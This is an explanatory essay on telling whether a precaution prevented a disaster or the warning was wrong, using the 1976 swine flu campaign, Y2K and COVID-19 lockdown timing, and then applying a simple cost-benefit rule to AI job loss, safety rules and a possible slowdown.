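When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the best way to tell whether a precaution prevented it or the warning was wrong is to look at people who didn't take the precaution. In 1976, about four in five Americans went unvaccinated, and swine flu didn't spread among them either, so the vaccine can't be the reason the pandemic failed to appear. Y2K is harder to judge because even organisations that made no effort of their own received repairs.

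AI will often be more like Y2K. If the leading companies adopt strict safety rules and no catastrophe follows, there may be no comparable careless companies to show what would have happened without the rules. People who warn about AI could make their claims easier to check by saying in advance what they expect to happen where nobody acts.

### Which past cases count?

One way to estimate the chance that a warning is right is to count how often similar warnings were right before. Of the four alarms in 1976, 1999, 2009 and 2020, only the last was followed by a disaster on the scale people feared, a rate of one in four. Adding SARS, bird flu, Ebola and Zika lowers the rate to one in eight for the United States. But if a warning counts as right whenever a new disease spreads widely in the country, the 2009 alarm was also right, and the rate for the seven disease alarms is two in seven.

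People judge a new event by comparing it with a set of past cases, called a reference class. Every event belongs to many such sets, and they lead to different conclusions. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest set for which there are reliable statistics. That works for car insurers, who have records of many thousands of similar drivers. For AI, the narrow sets are nearly empty, since no earlier technology could do a week of a programmer's work or help design its own successor. Broader sets, such as all machines that people expected to cause mass unemployment, contain plenty of cases but may leave out whatever makes AI different.

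Nobody has a neutral way to choose, but the choice doesn't always matter. A precaution that is worthwhile at a 5% chance of disaster is also worthwhile at a chance of one in eight or one in four.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can show what chance is high enough. Act if

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that acting would avoid if the harm came, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by L shows that acting makes sense only when p is at least C/L. L is often much smaller than the whole loss, because most precautions prevent only part of it.

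The officials of 1976 didn't reason this way. Neustadt and Fineberg's *Reflections* (1978), the closing chapter of their study of the affair, says that Sencer and his superior refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, calling it a strong possibility whose probability was unknown. The scientist Reuel Stallones told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC's advisers had essentially considered four cases, a pandemic or none, each with or without a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm. This reasoning treats C as zero, so any chance of a pandemic would have justified vaccinating everyone.

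Suppose an accountant is considering a retraining course that costs $12,000 in fees and lost pay. If she loses her job to AI, the course will save her $40,000 in lost income. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The threshold is 12,000/40,000, or 30%. She thinks she has a 40% chance of losing her job to AI, so under the rule she should take the course.

But she may not have to commit herself today. Suppose that in a year she will know whether her job is going, and that a course started then would still save her $30,000. Or suppose she can pay $4,000 for a first term that lasts a year, and drop out if her job turns out to be safe. Compared with doing nothing, her options are:

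| Choice | If she loses her job (40%) | If she keeps it (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the whole course now | +$28,000 | −$12,000 | +$4,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +$18,000 | $0 | +$7,200 |
| Take the first term, then decide | +$28,000 | −$4,000 | +$8,800 |

Waiting is better than committing now, even though her estimate is above the threshold, because she avoids a useless course if her job is safe. But if a late course would save her less than $22,000, she should commit now. Taking the first term is better than either, and it makes sense at any probability above 12.5%. A real decision would be harder because she would probably not be certain after only a year.

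Neustadt and Fineberg made much the same criticism of the 1976 campaign. Manufacturers had to start quickly, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but the government didn't have to decide in March whether to inject the whole country. It could have made the vaccine, stored it, and started vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a given size. One of the CDC's advisers had suggested a stockpile.

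Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic, because vaccinating 200 million people at the pace of the actual campaign would have taken about 44 weeks, though a visible epidemic would surely have sped up vaccination. A stockpile was still probably the better choice, because almost every expert Sencer heard from thought the chance of a pandemic was below 50%.

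### What a week was worth in 2020

With COVID-19, waiting for better information did great harm. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues estimated in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day before distancing took effect. At that rate, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week (1.21^7 ≈ 3.8). If England had taken the same steps a week earlier, and people had responded in the same way, it should have had about 74% fewer cases. Their simulation gave the same figure, along with 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

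They also estimated that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, because there would have been fewer cases to bring down. If so, acting sooner would have saved more lives and cost less.

For the United States, Arnold and colleagues cite a model by Pei and colleagues in which controls one week earlier would have prevented 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May (about 35,000), and controls two weeks earlier 89% (about 58,000). The model shifts the fall in transmission that began in mid-March back to 8 March or 1 March. This assumes that Americans would have stayed at home just as willingly before the deaths and school closures that alarmed them. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review from the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium at Johns Hopkins, adds that the model groups all the measures together and applies mainly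 to dense cities.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimated that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the inquiry had overstated its certainty by writing that modelling had "established" this. It also found that the calculation assumed that the voluntary measures of 16 March 2020, as well as the compulsory lockdown, came a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late.

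The voluntary measures matter because they were much less disruptive than a lockdown. The statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that British deaths had peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. People who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks before they died, so new infections may already have been falling when the lockdown began. In that case, just giving the advice of 16 March sooner might have saved many of the same lives. The inquiry thinks earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

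All these models estimate L for an alarm that turned out to be right. A government that reacted as strongly to every alarm would also have closed its schools for SARS, bird flu, Ebola and Zika. If only one alarm in eight is right, a lockdown at the first warning is worthwhile only if it prevents losses of more than eight times its cost when the alarm is right.

### Applying the rule to AI

Some of the proposals for responding to AI are cheap whether or not the forecasts are right. Learning to use the tools is one, though most of the cost is time. Shumer recommends spending $20 a month and an hour a day. The hours add up to about 180 in six months, worth $5,400 to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Weeks rejects his analogy but also tells readers to pay for current models. She suggests an hour a week, which comes to $780 over the same period. She reports that workers with AI skills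 earn 23% more, although they may differ from other workers in many ways. These skills are useful even if AI spreads slowly, but less so if it soon does whole jobs by itself.

Saving money also makes sense under almost any forecast. Savings help with illness or an ordinary recession, and people who turn out not to need them can spend them later. But families with nothing left at the end of the month can't take even a cheap precaution like this without help.

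Public support for displaced workers can be cheap if governments pay more only when more people lose their jobs, as with unemployment insurance. A legislature could pass a law now that funds longer benefits and retraining once job losses reach a set level, much like the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for vaccination. Choosing what to measure is the difficult part. A trigger based on layoffs would not count the Burning Glass Institute's missing office workers, who were never hired, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefit. A permanent new income for everyone would reach these people, but it would cost a great deal even if AI destroyed few jobs, so the case for it as a response to AI depends much more on the forecast being right.

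Safety rules also vary in strictness. Requiring companies to report accidents and let outsiders test their models would take some time and cost some money. These requirements would be worthwhile even if AI caused only moderate harm. They would also help governments decide whether they need stricter rules, much as the accountant's first term gives her time to find out more.

A slowdown, which most Americans say they want, is a much bigger bet. If the warnings are wrong, it delays new medicines and other benefits. If AI really could cause extinction, the possible loss is so large that even a small probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the probability at 5%. If a one-year pause reduced it by a tenth, to 4.5%, the expected number of deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive would fall by 41 million.

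But the reduction by a tenth is an invented number, and the result depends on it. If only the careful companies paused and less careful ones overtook them, the risk might rise to 5.5%, and the same calculation would give 41 million lives lost. So two people who agree on the danger can still disagree completely about a pause. To settle the disagreement, they would need evidence about whether governments could enforce a pause and what researchers would do with the time.

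Governments could also prepare for a slowdown without starting one, by working out how to verify it and agreeing on what would trigger it. In 1976 a scientist named Alexander asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make him change course, and what he would do instead. Both sides of the argument about AI could answer that question today. But a trigger is useful only if the evidence arrives in time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any signal that everyone will accept. And if AI research accelerates, as METR's report on Anthropic suggests it might, there could be little time between a clear sign and the harm.

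### What alarm costs

C also includes any harm the warning itself causes. A student who decided against radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's remark gave up a profession that was still hiring ten years later. If most students had done so, patients would now be waiting longer for scans. Changing careers is far harder to reverse than taking out a subscription, so it needs much better evidence. Weeks worries that the February 2020 comparison makes this kind of mistake more likely, because it makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial".

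Alarms can also make people trust later warnings less. In 2009, US health officials were still explaining what had gone wrong in 1976 in order to reassure people about the new vaccine, according to Relias Media. Officials had studied the earlier campaign carefully, but *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that the government's messages, the press coverage and the public's view of the vaccine still didn't match. If AI executives keep predicting mass unemployment by dates that pass without it, people may be less willing to listen to a later warning about something else, such as an AI that can help make a dangerous virus.

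How people word a warning affects how much trust they lose if nothing happens. Messonnier's warning in February 2020 left open how severe the epidemic would be, so she would not have had to retract it if the disease had turned out to be mild.
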